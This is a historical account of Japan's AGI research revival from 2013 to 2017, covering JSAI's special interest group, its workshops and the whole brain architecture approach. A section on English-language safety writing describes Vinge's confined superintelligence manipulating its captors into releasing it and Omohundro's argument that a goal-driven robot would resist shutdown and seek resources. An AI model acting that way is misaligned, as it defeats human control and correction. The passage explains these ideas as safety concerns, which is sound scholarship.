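# The revival of AGI research in Japan and its early safety discussions, 2013 to 2017

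## AGI, the singularity and AI safety before 2013

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, in Japanese 汎用人工知能) is artificial intelligence that can acquire many different skills, including skills for problems its designers did not foresee. In the early 2010s most AI researchers had narrower aims, and many found the pursuit of AGI a little embarrassing. Between 2013 and 2017 a small group made it respectable in Japan. They began by reading a book together, won recognition from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the field's national learned society, then founded a nonprofit and ran yearly hackathons. The internet company Dwango opened a laboratory for the same purpose. Members of the group also argued with each other and with critics about what would happen if they succeeded.

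Much of what the group argued about predated it: the original ambition of AI research, an expensive Japanese computer project of the 1980s, and English-language writing about machines more intelligent than people.

### Narrow AI and the retreat from the general kind

Three members of the group, Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise, surveyed the field for JSAI's 2014 conference. *Actuality in the field of artificial general intelligence* (2014) defines AGI by the intention behind its design. AGI is meant to learn a variety of skills, while other systems are designed with one given task in mind. AI for one task or one kind of task is called narrow AI. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, give chess, medical diagnosis and theorem proving as examples. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the term for machines that equal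 or exceed human intelligence at specific tasks. A narrow chess program may therefore beat every living player but be unable to diagnose a patient.

The founders of AI wanted to build general intelligence. Arakawa and colleagues attribute the field's retreat from that goal to problems in two research traditions, each of which struggled with what the other did well.

Symbolic AI stores knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by rules, on the hypothesis that this is enough for general intelligence. An early program, the General Problem Solver, split a goal into subgoals until simple rules of thumb could deal with each piece. It could solve small puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, but it learned nothing from solving them. Symbolic systems also faced the frame problem, in which a machine must search everything it knows for what is relevant before acting, and the search can take impractically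 long. They had trouble with human categories too, since people often sort things by likeness to a typical example and not by a definition. Nobody had settled how the machine would acquire its knowledge.

Neural networks are built to learn, adjusting many simple connected units in response to examples. They were weak at handling symbols, logic and language. A speaker can form endless new sentences from a finite set of rules, and researchers had no good way to get a network to do the same. Neither approach offered a clear path to AGI, so mainstream researchers settled for systems that behave intelligently in one setting.

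Pennachin and Goertzel thought that successes in narrow AI would add up to less than most people believed, because the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a whole mind. This is the main intellectual reason for treating AGI as a separate subject, but it was more a conjecture than a finding. They admitted that none of the approaches they had collected had been very successful yet.

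Arakawa and colleagues attribute the renewed interest in AGI after 2000 to faster computers and to progress in brain science, learning theory and robotics. By the time they wrote, they could also cite deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which had begun to do very well at recognising patterns. But they list cognitive architectures, robots, machine learning, brain-inspired designs and abstract mathematics side by side as possible routes. Researchers had revived the aim of building AGI without agreeing on a method.

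### The Fifth Generation project

Japan had already made one famous attempt at a leap in computing, the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. The government launched it in 1982 and set up an institute, ICOT, to run it. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* makes logical inference over stored knowledge central to future computing. Programmers would state facts and rules, and a machine with many processors working in parallel would draw the conclusions. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Gaines wrote of machines that would be closer to people in how they communicate and handle knowledge, and of the shock that the 1981 announcement caused in the West.

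Verdicts on the Fifth Generation project differed sharply when it ended. The government's committee for the project, 電子計算機基礎技術開発推進委員会, put the cost at about 54 billion yen over eleven years in its official final evaluation, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書* (1993), and judged that the project had met its core targets. The parallel machine made more than 150 million logical inferences a second, against a goal of 100 million. The original plan also included intelligent interfaces for speech and images. The researchers found that treating speech and images as knowledge takes an enormous stock of organised background knowledge, so they narrowed the work and never built those interfaces. The committee left pattern recognition and learning to later research. AGI researchers in 2014 saw deep learning making progress in largely these abilities.

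In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel (1992) called Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project an outstanding scientific success. He had followed it sympathetically since before it began, and admitted that some might think him biased. He also wrote that an economist would have to call it a total failure for the time being, with an impact close to zero. A *New York Times* story filed from Tokyo on 4 June 1992, the date of Bibel's report, described a $400 million effort "fizzling to a close" without the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told the paper that critics in Japan and abroad now faulted it for having "failed to achieve such grand goals".

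Bibel attributed the bad press to the project's first report. He said it had included, for political reasons, a sweeping vision of what knowledge engineering might do, and that the public mistook this vision for the project's target. His explanation seems right, if incomplete. The project did fairly well by its own technical aims but badly by the hopes it had raised.

It is harder to say how much this lowered the standing of large AI goals in Japan. Pennachin and Goertzel count the project as an attempt at true AGI that failed for want of a theory of mind. They think much of the AI community wrongly concluded that building an integrated general system is a bad idea, though they were outsiders with their own AGI project. The evidence from Japan is indirect. In 1996 the journal of Japan's Information Processing Society ran an article titled *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?* (1996). JSAI's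 *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 2* (2014) carried a special feature on the project and the future of AI, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, a co-author of the 2014 survey, was one of its three editors. Researchers were therefore still discussing the project when the AGI group formed. But researchers in other countries had also retreated to narrow AI, for the technical reasons above, so the project is unlikely to have been the main cause. At most, it gave Japanese researchers a costly example from their own country.

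### How AGI got its name

In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" as a book title around 2002. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of essays on broadly capable AI, and Goertzel had emailed friends for ideas because the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He learned afterwards that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on technology and its risks. Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", had two drawbacks. It implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and the philosopher John Searle already used it for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

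In the preface to *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) say that they are giving a name to a body of work that had none. (Goertzel remembers the book's date as 2005, and Arakawa and colleagues give 2006.) According to the introduction, many colleagues treated AGI like a perpetual motion machine. The editors replied that well-established physics rules out perpetual motion, while no known science rules out AGI. Their reply did not address whether anyone was close to building it, and the contributors disagreed on how to do so. Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfectly general agent that no real computer can run, while Hugo de Garis wanted to evolve neural circuits and assemble them into a mind.

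Yearly AGI conferences began in 2008 and gave researchers still pursuing AI's original goal a place to publish. The AGI Society, which hosts the conferences, says these researchers needed a separate name for that goal because mainstream AI had turned to problem-specific solutions.

### The singularity according to Good and Kurzweil

A machine that could do everything a human mind does could also do AI research. The British mathematician I. J. Good built an argument on this in 1965, in a passage that the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting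 "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. A machine intelligence so far beyond any human's is now usually called superintelligence.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but its failure does not undermine his argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument's weak point is that it gives no reason to think each improvement makes the next one easy. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get more intelligent, the explosion dies out. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that designers needed to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

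Vinge called this idea the singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than ours would be driving events. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first use of the idea in print to a January 1983 magazine piece.

Kurzweil's version of the singularity is the one that caught on in Japan. It also includes machines that redesign themselves, but he dates it by extrapolating the exponential growth of information technology. The research group AI Impacts reconstructs his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and all living people together about 10²⁶. If the trend holds, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a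 year on computing, one year's purchases will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil therefore sets the date at 2045, which the physicist Takuya Matsuda put into a book title and Japanese readers came to know as the "2045 problem".

The two versions also differ in what happens to humans. In Good's, the machine surpasses them, and their safety depends on how it behaves. Kurzweil expects people to put tiny robots into their bloodstreams and merge with the technology. He discusses dangers such as engineered viruses, but thinks that giving up the technologies would only lead people to continue the work in secret.

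Arakawa and colleagues were skeptical of the forecast. They noted that Kurzweil gives no concrete method for building AGI, and the calculation above does cover only hardware. For the software, Kurzweil relied on reverse-engineering the brain, and expected effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. Arakawa and colleagues also put little trust in surveys from 2009 to 2011 in which AI experts expected AGI within a few decades. Experts had been making similar predictions for decades. Arakawa and colleagues suggested listing the cognitive functions and the available methods to find the gaps.

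### What English-language safety writers had said by 2014

Good had predicted that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later English-language writing on AI safety is about that condition.

The oldest relevant term is "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) asked what design and goal structure would make a human-level or superhuman AI benevolent. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, defines a friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. For example, a friendly AI in charge of a city's water supply would keep the water clean because the residents' good is among its own goals, whether or not an inspector is watching. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial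 Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues tie this work directly to Good by describing the purpose of Yudkowsky's institute as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

The control problem is the question of how people can keep control of a machine much cleverer than they are. The name spread with *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, but Vinge had already described the problem in his 1993 essay. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines and using only their results. Vinge argued that confinement would not work, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" for the captors that also opened the door. Vinge also doubted that building strict rules into the machine would work,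 because he expected safe rules to make it less able, so that competition would favour the dangerous models.

Bostrom named two further ideas in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips. The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely, but it undercuts the hope that a clever enough machine would work out for itself what is good and then do it.

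Instrumental convergence is the claim that machines with very different final goals would have reason to seek many of the same means. Steve Omohundro argued for it at the first AGI conference, in 2008, using the example of a chess-playing robot. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess cannot win if it is switched off, and it plays better with more computing power. Without special precautions, it will therefore resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, even without any malice.

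The last of these terms to appear was "value alignment". The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell used it in November 2014, in an online comment on the dangers of AI, for research on getting machines to share human values. For example, a delivery robot told only to be quick could knock people over because its makers didn't tell it to consider pedestrians' safety.

These dates limit what one can fairly expect of Japanese writers. By 2013 the term "friendly AI" was twelve years old, and anyone who looked could find it. The two theses had been in print for about a year. "Value alignment" was not yet in circulation, so leaving it out was not an oversight. Writers could also express the worry without any of these terms. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that circulated in draft from 2011, Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote of the challenge of making AI operate safely as it approaches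 humans in intelligence.

These discussions also reached Japan directly. In December 2012 the AGI conference met in Oxford alongside a second meeting, AGI Impacts, on the consequences of AGI, and Yamakawa attended. According to the blog post *AGI in Japan, 2014* (2014), JSAI's journal reported on both meetings in May 2013.

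## From reading group to official research group

Hiroshi Yamakawa, then at Fujitsu Laboratories, contributed a paper to the Oxford conference of December 2012. The paper proposed that the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, could help engineers with the frame problem. The trip prompted Yamakawa to start AGI activities in Japan, according to *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), an article in Dentsu-ho, the online magazine of the advertising company Dentsu.

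Yamakawa's interest was much older. In the lecture slides *全脳アーキテクチャ・アプローチ* ("The whole brain architecture approach"), Yamakawa (2017) recalls a 1992 doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. In the 1990s Yamakawa hoped to combine reinforcement learning and many-layered neural networks into one learning system, but couldn't. According to the slides, basic research of this kind was not possible in the 2000s.

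Fujitsu had also held a symposium on the singularity in September 2012. Naoya Arakawa writes in *AGI in Japan, 2014* that, as far as he knows, it was the first public presentation on AGI in Japan. JSAI's journal printed the talks in Japanese in May 2013, two months before the reading group first met.

### The reading group

In July 2013 some JSAI members met in Tokyo to read *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, and they continued to meet every month. Rafal Rzepka, a language-processing researcher at Hokkaido University, brought Goertzel to the second meeting, in August. Rzepka wrote in *AGI Japan Meeting No 2* (2013) that the visit was meant as a surprise for the members and that "usually you don't do this in Japan."

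A year later the group had about 20 members, a web page and a Facebook group. It had started to call itself a special interest group, though JSAI had not recognised it. The members planned to read articles on cognitive architectures, which are designs for how the parts of a mind fit together, and to prepare a book on AGI. The group was much smaller than the whole brain architecture study group, which Yamakawa also helped to run and which drew about 200 people to its seminars in Tokyo.

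### The May 2014 journal issue and convention session

The reading group first reached the whole society through its journal. JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 29 No. 3 (May. 2014)* (2014) carried a special feature introducing AGI, edited by Yamakawa and Ryutaro Ichise of the National Institute of Informatics. Its eight items were:

- an introduction by the two editors
- a survey of the field by Goertzel, in translation
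- a translated roadmap to human-level AGI by twelve researchers from abroad
- a report by Arakawa and Rzepka on the 2013 AGI conference
- an explanation of Hutter's AIXI
- an article by Takuya Matsuda on the year 2045
- a short piece by the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara on what he expected of AGI
- a report by the editors on the group's own activities.

The roadmap by Adams and colleagues (2014), *人間レベルの汎用人工知能の実現に向けた展望* ("Prospects for achieving human-level AGI"), was the closest thing in the issue to a research plan. They draw the main themes of AGI from developmental psychology, so that a machine would gain abilities in roughly the order a child does. They then choose tasks and environments for testing it and set out seven scenarios as milestones. Rzepka, Ichise and Yamakawa were among the translators.

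None of the eight titles describes a new result from Japan. The feature was an introduction to AGI research and an invitation to join it, a reasonable aim for a ten-month-old reading group. It is weaker evidence of what JSAI as a whole thought, because Yamakawa and Ichise were leading members of the group they were introducing. Yamakawa had also just co-edited the journal's feature on the Fifth Generation project, so the group had an insider who could get AGI into print. JSAI was at least willing to publish it.

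The same month, JSAI's annual convention included a two-part organised session on AGI, which more than 50 people attended. The convention had 14 tracks and over 1,000 participants, so an even split would have put about 70 people in each room. Attendance was therefore fairly ordinary, which was a change for a subject many researchers had found embarrassing. The speakers also discussed social issues, as did a separate panel on the film *Transcendence*.

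### What the 2014 survey considered unsolved

Arakawa and colleagues presented their survey at this session as a tutorial for people new to AGI. Besides the history and the doubts about forecasts, it lists four problems that stood between the AI of 2014 and general intelligence.

The three authors began with the frame problem and were unsure whether it affects every kind of machine or only those that reason with symbols. A system that works by association might escape it, because it would retrieve the most closely related information first.

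Symbol grounding is the problem of how symbols get their meaning from interaction with the world. A program can store the statement that apples are red without connecting the word "apple" to an actual apple. A robot has to link arbitrary symbols to what its sensors detect. Arakawa and colleagues thought that a body would help with this, and saw this as an opportunity for Japan, which already had strong research groups in cognitive robotics.

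Language use is on the list, although it might look like a special skill. If evolution built a language faculty into the human brain, language is one function among many. But language is also closely tied to logic, and if logic is general, language may be too. The main practical difficulty was ambiguity. Statistical methods could often pick the likelier reading of a sentence, but a full solution seemed to require a machine that really understands what it reads, which would bring back the problem of grounding.

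Imagination, the last of the four, is the ability to represent situations that are not here and now: the past, the future, or how things look to somebody else. People need it to work out what others are thinking, so a machine without it would also lack social intelligence.

The list indicates what the group took AGI to be. Because the problems overlap, a researcher could not expect to solve one in isolation and add the others later. Arakawa and colleagues concluded that AGI would need people from robotics, linguistics, machine learning, psychology and brain science to work together and to learn the basics of each other's fields. This need is also an argument for having a society, or at least a group within one.

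They were also dissatisfied with the available tests. In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in a text conversation, so the test measures how well the machine deceives a judge, not how general its intelligence is. It also can't measure abilities that require a body. They preferred contests such as RoboCup@Home, in which robots carry out complex household tasks that involve people.

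All four problems are about what a machine can do. The survey has no section on what goals an AGI might have or how people would control it. The researchers who wrote it discussed such questions elsewhere but did not present them to newcomers as part of the research problem.

### Recognition in September 2015

JSAI officially recognised the Special Interest Group on Artificial General Intelligence (SIG-AGI) in September 2015. Yamakawa, by then at Dwango's AI laboratory, became its chair and Ichise its lead manager. Arakawa and Satoru Shimada, of the robotics company ZMP, were the other officers.

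The founding symposium took place on 30 September at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. It was free and lasted an hour and three quarters. In its announcement, SIG-AGI (2015) said that people had long regarded AGI as difficult, but deep learning had made it a field worth investing in. Goertzel gave an hour-long talk on whether an AGI needs a body, comparing robot bodies with virtual ones. Ichise then gave a fifteen-minute talk on the state of AGI research.

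Goertzel was already in Tokyo for a sold-out *WIRED* Japan event on the singularity, held the day before to an audience of over 600. He told them that his talk of human-level AI had made him seem a bit odd in the 1980s and 1990s, but that large companies and governments were now pursuing it. The public had become interested in AGI at about the same time as JSAI recognised it, and on a much larger scale.

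After the symposium, people from SIG-AGI and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), the new nonprofit, talked with the overseas AGI community about setting up an open, worldwide collaboration on AGI. In *AGI in Japan, 2016* (2016), Arakawa describes the plan as similar to OpenAI. OpenAI's own launch in December 2015 seems to have ended the plan.

### What a "type 2" group gets

JSAI sorts its special interest groups into three types, and SIG-AGI is type 2. A type 1 group covers an established field, such as knowledge-based systems or spoken dialogue, and distributes its meeting papers in book form. The organiser of a type 2 group has more freedom in running it, so that the group can respond quickly as its field changes. A type 3 group has a fixed goal and a time limit. Most of JSAI's groups are type 2, and their subjects include finance, medicine and the skills of musicians and surgeons.

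Recognition let the AGI researchers hold meetings under JSAI's name, usually two to four a year, and take part in the joint conference where many of the society's groups meet. Their papers went into a JSAI series of technical reports and became eligible for the society's incentive award, which goes to about 5 percent of the papers the groups present each year. It probably mattered to students choosing a subject that AGI papers now had a recognised venue.

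JSAI's recognition of SIG-AGI was not a scientific endorsement. The organiser of a type 2 group decides what it does, so JSAI did not have to take a view on whether AGI was feasible. The decision was not unusual either. The society's journal reported on the symposium in JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 31 No.1 (jan. 2016)* (2016), next to reports on two other new groups, for web science and medical AI. Recognition is not always permanent, and JSAI's groups on molecular biology and behaviour change have since closed. SIG-AGI gained a venue, but JSAI's description of the system mentions no research grants, and the group's members still had to find money elsewhere.

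Before official recognition, the AGI researchers had already been able to run convention sessions in 2014 and May 2015. The 2015 session had two parts, one on models of the hippocampus and the other on social and ethical questions. The researchers did not have a regular series of workshops with published papers until the group was recognized.

### What the workshops produced

SIG-AGI held its first workshop in December 2015, three more in 2016 and three in 2017. J-STAGE, Japan's online platform for scholarly publications, lists the papers. The table sorts 38 papers from five workshops by the main subject of their abstracts. "Brain models" covers papers that model a part of the brain or use its layout as a design, and "other technical" covers the remaining work on algorithms, robots, theory and testing.

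| Workshop | Brain models | Other technical | Society | Safety | No abstract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, December 2015 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2nd, March 2016 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3rd, September 2016 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6th, September 2017 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 7th, November 2017 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 6 | 24 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 38 |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, *Constructing AGI enabling "Breathing Aung" Human-AI Interaction* (2015) is about machines that could coordinate with people without words, as close partners do. Its abstract mentions an interest in combining deep learning with brain science, but its main subject is human-AI interaction, so it counts here as other technical work.

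The first workshop had the most papers on the social effects of AGI, which made up a third of its total. *Artificial General Intelligence and Social Design* (Sakurai, 2015) discusses job losses, and other papers cover risk management, economic growth and patents. The four later workshops in the table had only one paper in that column, on how to organise and promote AGI research.

The only safety paper came last, in November 2017. According to the abstract in JSAI's record of the seventh workshop (2017), it derives a theory of AI from the foundations of mathematics, including the necessary and sufficient conditions of "intelligence, ethics and safety", so even there safety was one of three subjects. Counting the two papers on job losses and risk management under safety instead of society would bring the total to three out of 38.

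These numbers understate the group's interest in social questions because they leave out the annual convention. JSAI (2016) invited papers for a SIG-AGI session at the May 2017 convention titled "AGI and its effects on society". The fourth workshop, in 2016, also included a talk on this subject. Nishida's *人間調和型人工知能をめざして* ("Towards AI in harmony with people", 2016) reviewed the history of AI and its effects on society, and proposed a research agenda to bring AI and society closer together. But the workshops included very little about how to control an AGI.

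The technical papers varied in how much they had to do with generality. One of the most relevant, by Sakai, Arakawa and Yamakawa in JSAI's record of the second workshop (2016), was about a testing problem that follows directly from the definition of AGI. If people judge an AGI only by its scores, a programmer can write separate instructions for every task in the test, and the result will look general without being able to learn anything. Sakai, Arakawa and Yamakawa proposed considering a program's length as well as its performance, since a program full of special cases is long. In a very small test of the idea, they compared code length with running time for programs that sort lists.

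Other papers would have fitted just as well into a meeting on narrow AI. One paper at the first workshop was about sign language recognition. Kobayashi and Shirayama combined several neural networks to predict the Nikkei 225 share index. Their project appears in JSAI's record of the third workshop (2016) and again at the seventh. The group seems to have accepted work that used deep learning in an interesting way, whether or not it led towards a general system. This kept the programme full, but it means the number of papers is a poor measure of AGI research.

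Six of the 19 papers at the first three workshops were on brain models, compared with none of the 19 at the last two in the table. The topic still came up in between. In *ヒトレベル汎用人工知能実現に向けたげっ歯類レベル認知アーキテクチャのHAIへの応用の検討*, presented at the fifth workshop, Osawa and Imai (2017) discussed what people could do with a rodent-level AGI, a milestone on the brain-inspired route to human-level AGI. A likely reason for the decline is that people who wanted to model AGI on the brain's layout now had WBAI's seminars and hackathons.

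By the sixth workshop, in 2017, the series had come to depend heavily on a few people. Masahiko Osawa was an author of five of the eleven papers in JSAI's record of the event. One proposed Minidora as a new milestone for AGI. Minidora is a small character from the manga and anime series *Doraemon* who can't speak but gets along with people. Another tested whether a player without natural language could play *shiritori*, a game in which each word must begin with the last sound of the one before. The rules make the next word easy to predict, and the experiment suggested that this is enough to keep a game going.

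The same workshop included more theoretical work, such as introductions to AIXI and to the theory of prediction behind it. Satoshi Hikida tested a published method in which a program learns out of "curiosity", meaning that it gets a reward for finding things it can't yet predict. The original researchers had tried it on two stages of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* Hikida tried it on more stages and confirmed that what the program learned on one carried over to others.

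### Members, money and doubters

The group's following grew much faster than its output. By December 2017 its Facebook group had more than 2,000 members, according to *AGI in Japan, 2017* (2017), Arakawa's round-up for that year. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 20 or so members of 2014, who met to read and discuss, because anyone curious about AGI could join on Facebook. The first workshop had twelve papers, and no later workshop in the table had more.

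Funding grew more slowly. In 2014 Arakawa described Japanese AGI research as a grass-roots activity without major funding from the government or large companies. Dwango soon began to fund a few people when it opened its laboratory. The government also began to fund intelligent robotics, a five-year project comparing AI with the brain, and other related work that might contribute to AGI, though mostly not under that name. In 2017 Arakawa still distinguished these "professional", nationally funded programmes from groups such as SIG-AGI.

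It is harder to say who inside JSAI doubted the aim. The accounts of doubt come mainly from supporters of AGI, who tend to blame whole institutions. At the sixth workshop, Iwami and colleagues complained that companies, scientists and academic societies still hardly understood how important AGI was. They were seeking support for their own project, a research organisation run on a blockchain, so they had a reason to overstate the problem. Arakawa gives a more concrete sign in his 2016 round-up, where he reports that WBAI had looked for collaborators around the world because it could not find enough researchers in Japan.

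This looks more like indifference than opposition. A JSAI member who thought AGI was decades away had no need to argue against SIG-AGI and could go to another session. Some of the clearest doubts in print came from inside the group, in the 2014 survey, which criticized Kurzweil and expert forecasts. The survey questioned dates and methods but still treated AGI as the right thing to work on.

By 2016 AGI was at least a normal subject in JSAI's publications. Yamakawa co-edited the feature on JSAI's 30th anniversary in its journal, *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 31 No.4 (July. 2016)* (2016), and SIG-AGI held an event at the anniversary. In October JSAI and the Information Processing Society of Japan published a joint feature on what AI is. Yamakawa's *人工知能のホットトピック* ("Hot topics in AI") (2016), which appeared in that feature, presented AGI and brain-inspired AI as directions for the field after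 deep learning. AGI's place in JSAI still depended heavily on the people who had started the reading group, including Yamakawa.

### The group since 2017

SIG-AGI has continued to hold about three meetings a year. In February 2021 it invited Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research organisation, to speak on risk analysis and AGI (SIG-AGI, 2021). The 28th meeting, in 2024, included a panel on the "AI Scientist", as Rzepka reports in *SIG-AGI-28 @ SIGAIs 2024* (2024). JSAI's journal devoted its first issue of 2025 to AGI, and the manga artist Shun Iwasawa drew the group for the cover, which Rzepka shows in *SIG-AGI JSAI Magazine cover* (2025).

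The 32nd meeting took place on 19 March 2026 at the Institute of Science Tokyo and online. SIG-AGI was still a type 2 group, and three of its four founding officers were still in office. Yamakawa remained chair, and Rzepka had succeeded Ichise as lead manager. SIG-AGI (2026) listed seven talks in the programme, including ones on training people for job interviews with a language model, networks that imitate the firing of nerve cells, and certifying AGI. The invited speaker, Roy Siegelmann of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke on the ethical alignment of large language models and the risk that a model too closely aligned with prevailing opinion will repeat that opinion's errors.

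## The technical case for building AGI from the brain's layout

The 2014 survey described several routes to AGI without choosing among them. Some of the Japanese researchers had already chosen the whole brain architecture (WBA), a plan to build AGI from machine-learning modules connected the way brain regions are. The argument for this plan made AGI seem like something engineers could start on right away.

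Yamakawa, Yuji Ichisugi and Yutaka Matsuo did most to spread this argument. Ichisugi, of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), had worked on programming languages before he began working on models of the brain in 2005. Matsuo worked on deep learning at the University of Tokyo and edited JSAI's journal from 2012 to 2014.

The main claim is the whole brain architecture (WBA) central hypothesis, which *Design and Development of a Generic Software Platform for Cognitive Computing* (Takahashi, Itaya and colleagues, 2015) sets out. It holds that the brain owes its abilities to a particular combination of machine learners, each with a well-defined function, and that people can build a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level by imitating that combination with artificial learners.

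The plan is much less ambitious than simulating the brain, which would require copying individual nerve cells and their connections. Ichisugi compared it to taking hints from birds to build a good aeroplane. In *Understanding AGI* (2017), an interview by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Yamakawa called it an engineering approach that uses "the brain's hard wiring as a reference".

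### Each organ as a learning machine

The argument starts from computational neuroscience, which describes parts of the brain by the computations they perform. Ichisugi (2014), in *Feasibility of the Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that models of all the main organs involved in intelligence already existed, though they were incomplete. Each organ seemed to be a different kind of learning machine:

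- The cerebral cortex, the thin outer sheet of the brain, finds regularities in what the senses deliver, without anyone labelling the examples.
- The basal ganglia, deep inside the brain, do reinforcement learning.
- The hippocampus is an associative memory, which can recall a whole pattern from a part of it.
- The cerebellum learns to correct errors, which helps to make movements smooth.

Ichisugi thought the combination of the basal ganglia and the hippocampus mattered most for generality. The basal ganglia can make any kind of decision and the hippocampus can store any kind of association, so they resemble a computer's processor and memory. A computer with these two parts can run any program. Unlike an ordinary computer, the brain has to learn its programs.

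Ichisugi (2014) sketched how the parts might work together when a hungry person sees a piece of bread. One area of the cortex selects the motive of eating it. Another turns the motive into a plan to reach out, grasp the bread and bring it to the mouth. Lower areas turn each step into a hand movement and then into forces in particular muscles. At every level the brain would learn the value of an action in a given situation, as in reinforcement learning. The sketch, which Ichisugi labelled a personal view, appears in his slides for the study group's second meeting, *大脳皮質と Deep Learning* ("The cerebral cortex and deep learning").

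Ichisugi called the common suspicion that the brain relies on an undiscovered principle a modern form of vitalism, the old belief that living things contain a special life force. The successful models in computational neuroscience were all quite ordinary and ran on ordinary computers. If Ichisugi is right, AGI can be built without a scientific revolution and needs only better parts and a way to connect them.

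But knowing what kind of learning an organ does doesn't give researchers an algorithm that does it as well as the organ. Ichisugi's list of parts was also weakest for the brain regions that matter most for human-level thought. The slides list a "state transition machine" for the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, and a sentence parser for the language areas, each with a question mark.

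### What deep learning added

Models of brain organs had existed for years without leading to AGI, so anyone arguing for this approach had to explain what had changed. Matsuo did so in a June 2015 lecture, *人工知能の未来* ("The future of AI").

Matsuo asked why AI had failed so far. If the brain is an information processor, a program should be able to do the same processing. His answer was that people had always had to choose the representation, the terms in which a machine describes the world. For example, someone who wants a program to predict incomes has to decide whether to give it people's ages, jobs or favourite colours. The program can find patterns in the data it is given, but it cannot detect that an important variable is missing.

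Matsuo blamed the frame problem and the symbol grounding problem on this same need for people to choose the terms. Deep learning lets the machine find its own features. One method trains a network to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Matsuo compared this seemingly pointless task to handing a shop a 10,000-yen note and getting one back, but the network can succeed only by finding a compact description of its input. Image-recognition results gave good evidence that such features worked. The slides *Will AI surpass human intelligence?* (Matsuo, 2016) show the best error rate in a yearly contest falling from 25.7 percent in 2011 to 16.4 percent in 2012, when a deep network won. By February 2015 a network had beaten the human error rate of 5.1 percent.

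Matsuo concluded that researchers should return to AI's original hypothesis, that machines could match human intelligence, because the reason they had found against it was gone. This is a good argument for trying again but a weaker one for expecting success, because researchers discover the next obstacle only after getting past the last one.

Takahashi and colleagues went further and wrote that deep learning had essentially solved the frame problem, symbol grounding and the difficulty of giving machines knowledge. Two of the co-authors, Arakawa and Yamakawa, had listed the frame problem and symbol grounding as open in their survey only a year earlier. Deep learning had made impressive progress in between, but mostly in recognising images and playing simple video games. The company DeepMind combined deep learning with reinforcement learning in a network that beat the best human scores in about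 half of some 60 Atari games. In a November 2016 lecture, Matsuo said that the remaining games were puzzles and adventures that require memory and thought.

To a supporter of WBA, these failures were encouraging. The network had rough counterparts to the visual cortex and basal ganglia but none to the hippocampus, so an obvious next step was to add one.

### Ichisugi's model of the cortex

Ichisugi's main technical contribution was a model of the cortex called BESOM. The human cortex has about 50 areas, which together produce recognition, planning, movement and language. The areas differ in their connections and tasks but share a similar internal structure. If one principle explained how every area works, an engineer would need only one good algorithm and a diagram of how the areas connect.

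Ichisugi's candidate for that principle was the Bayesian network, a set of uncertain quantities linked by probabilities. When a new observation comes in, the network revises its beliefs about everything connected to it. Each node combines evidence from below with expectations from above:

belief ∝ evidence from below × expectation from above

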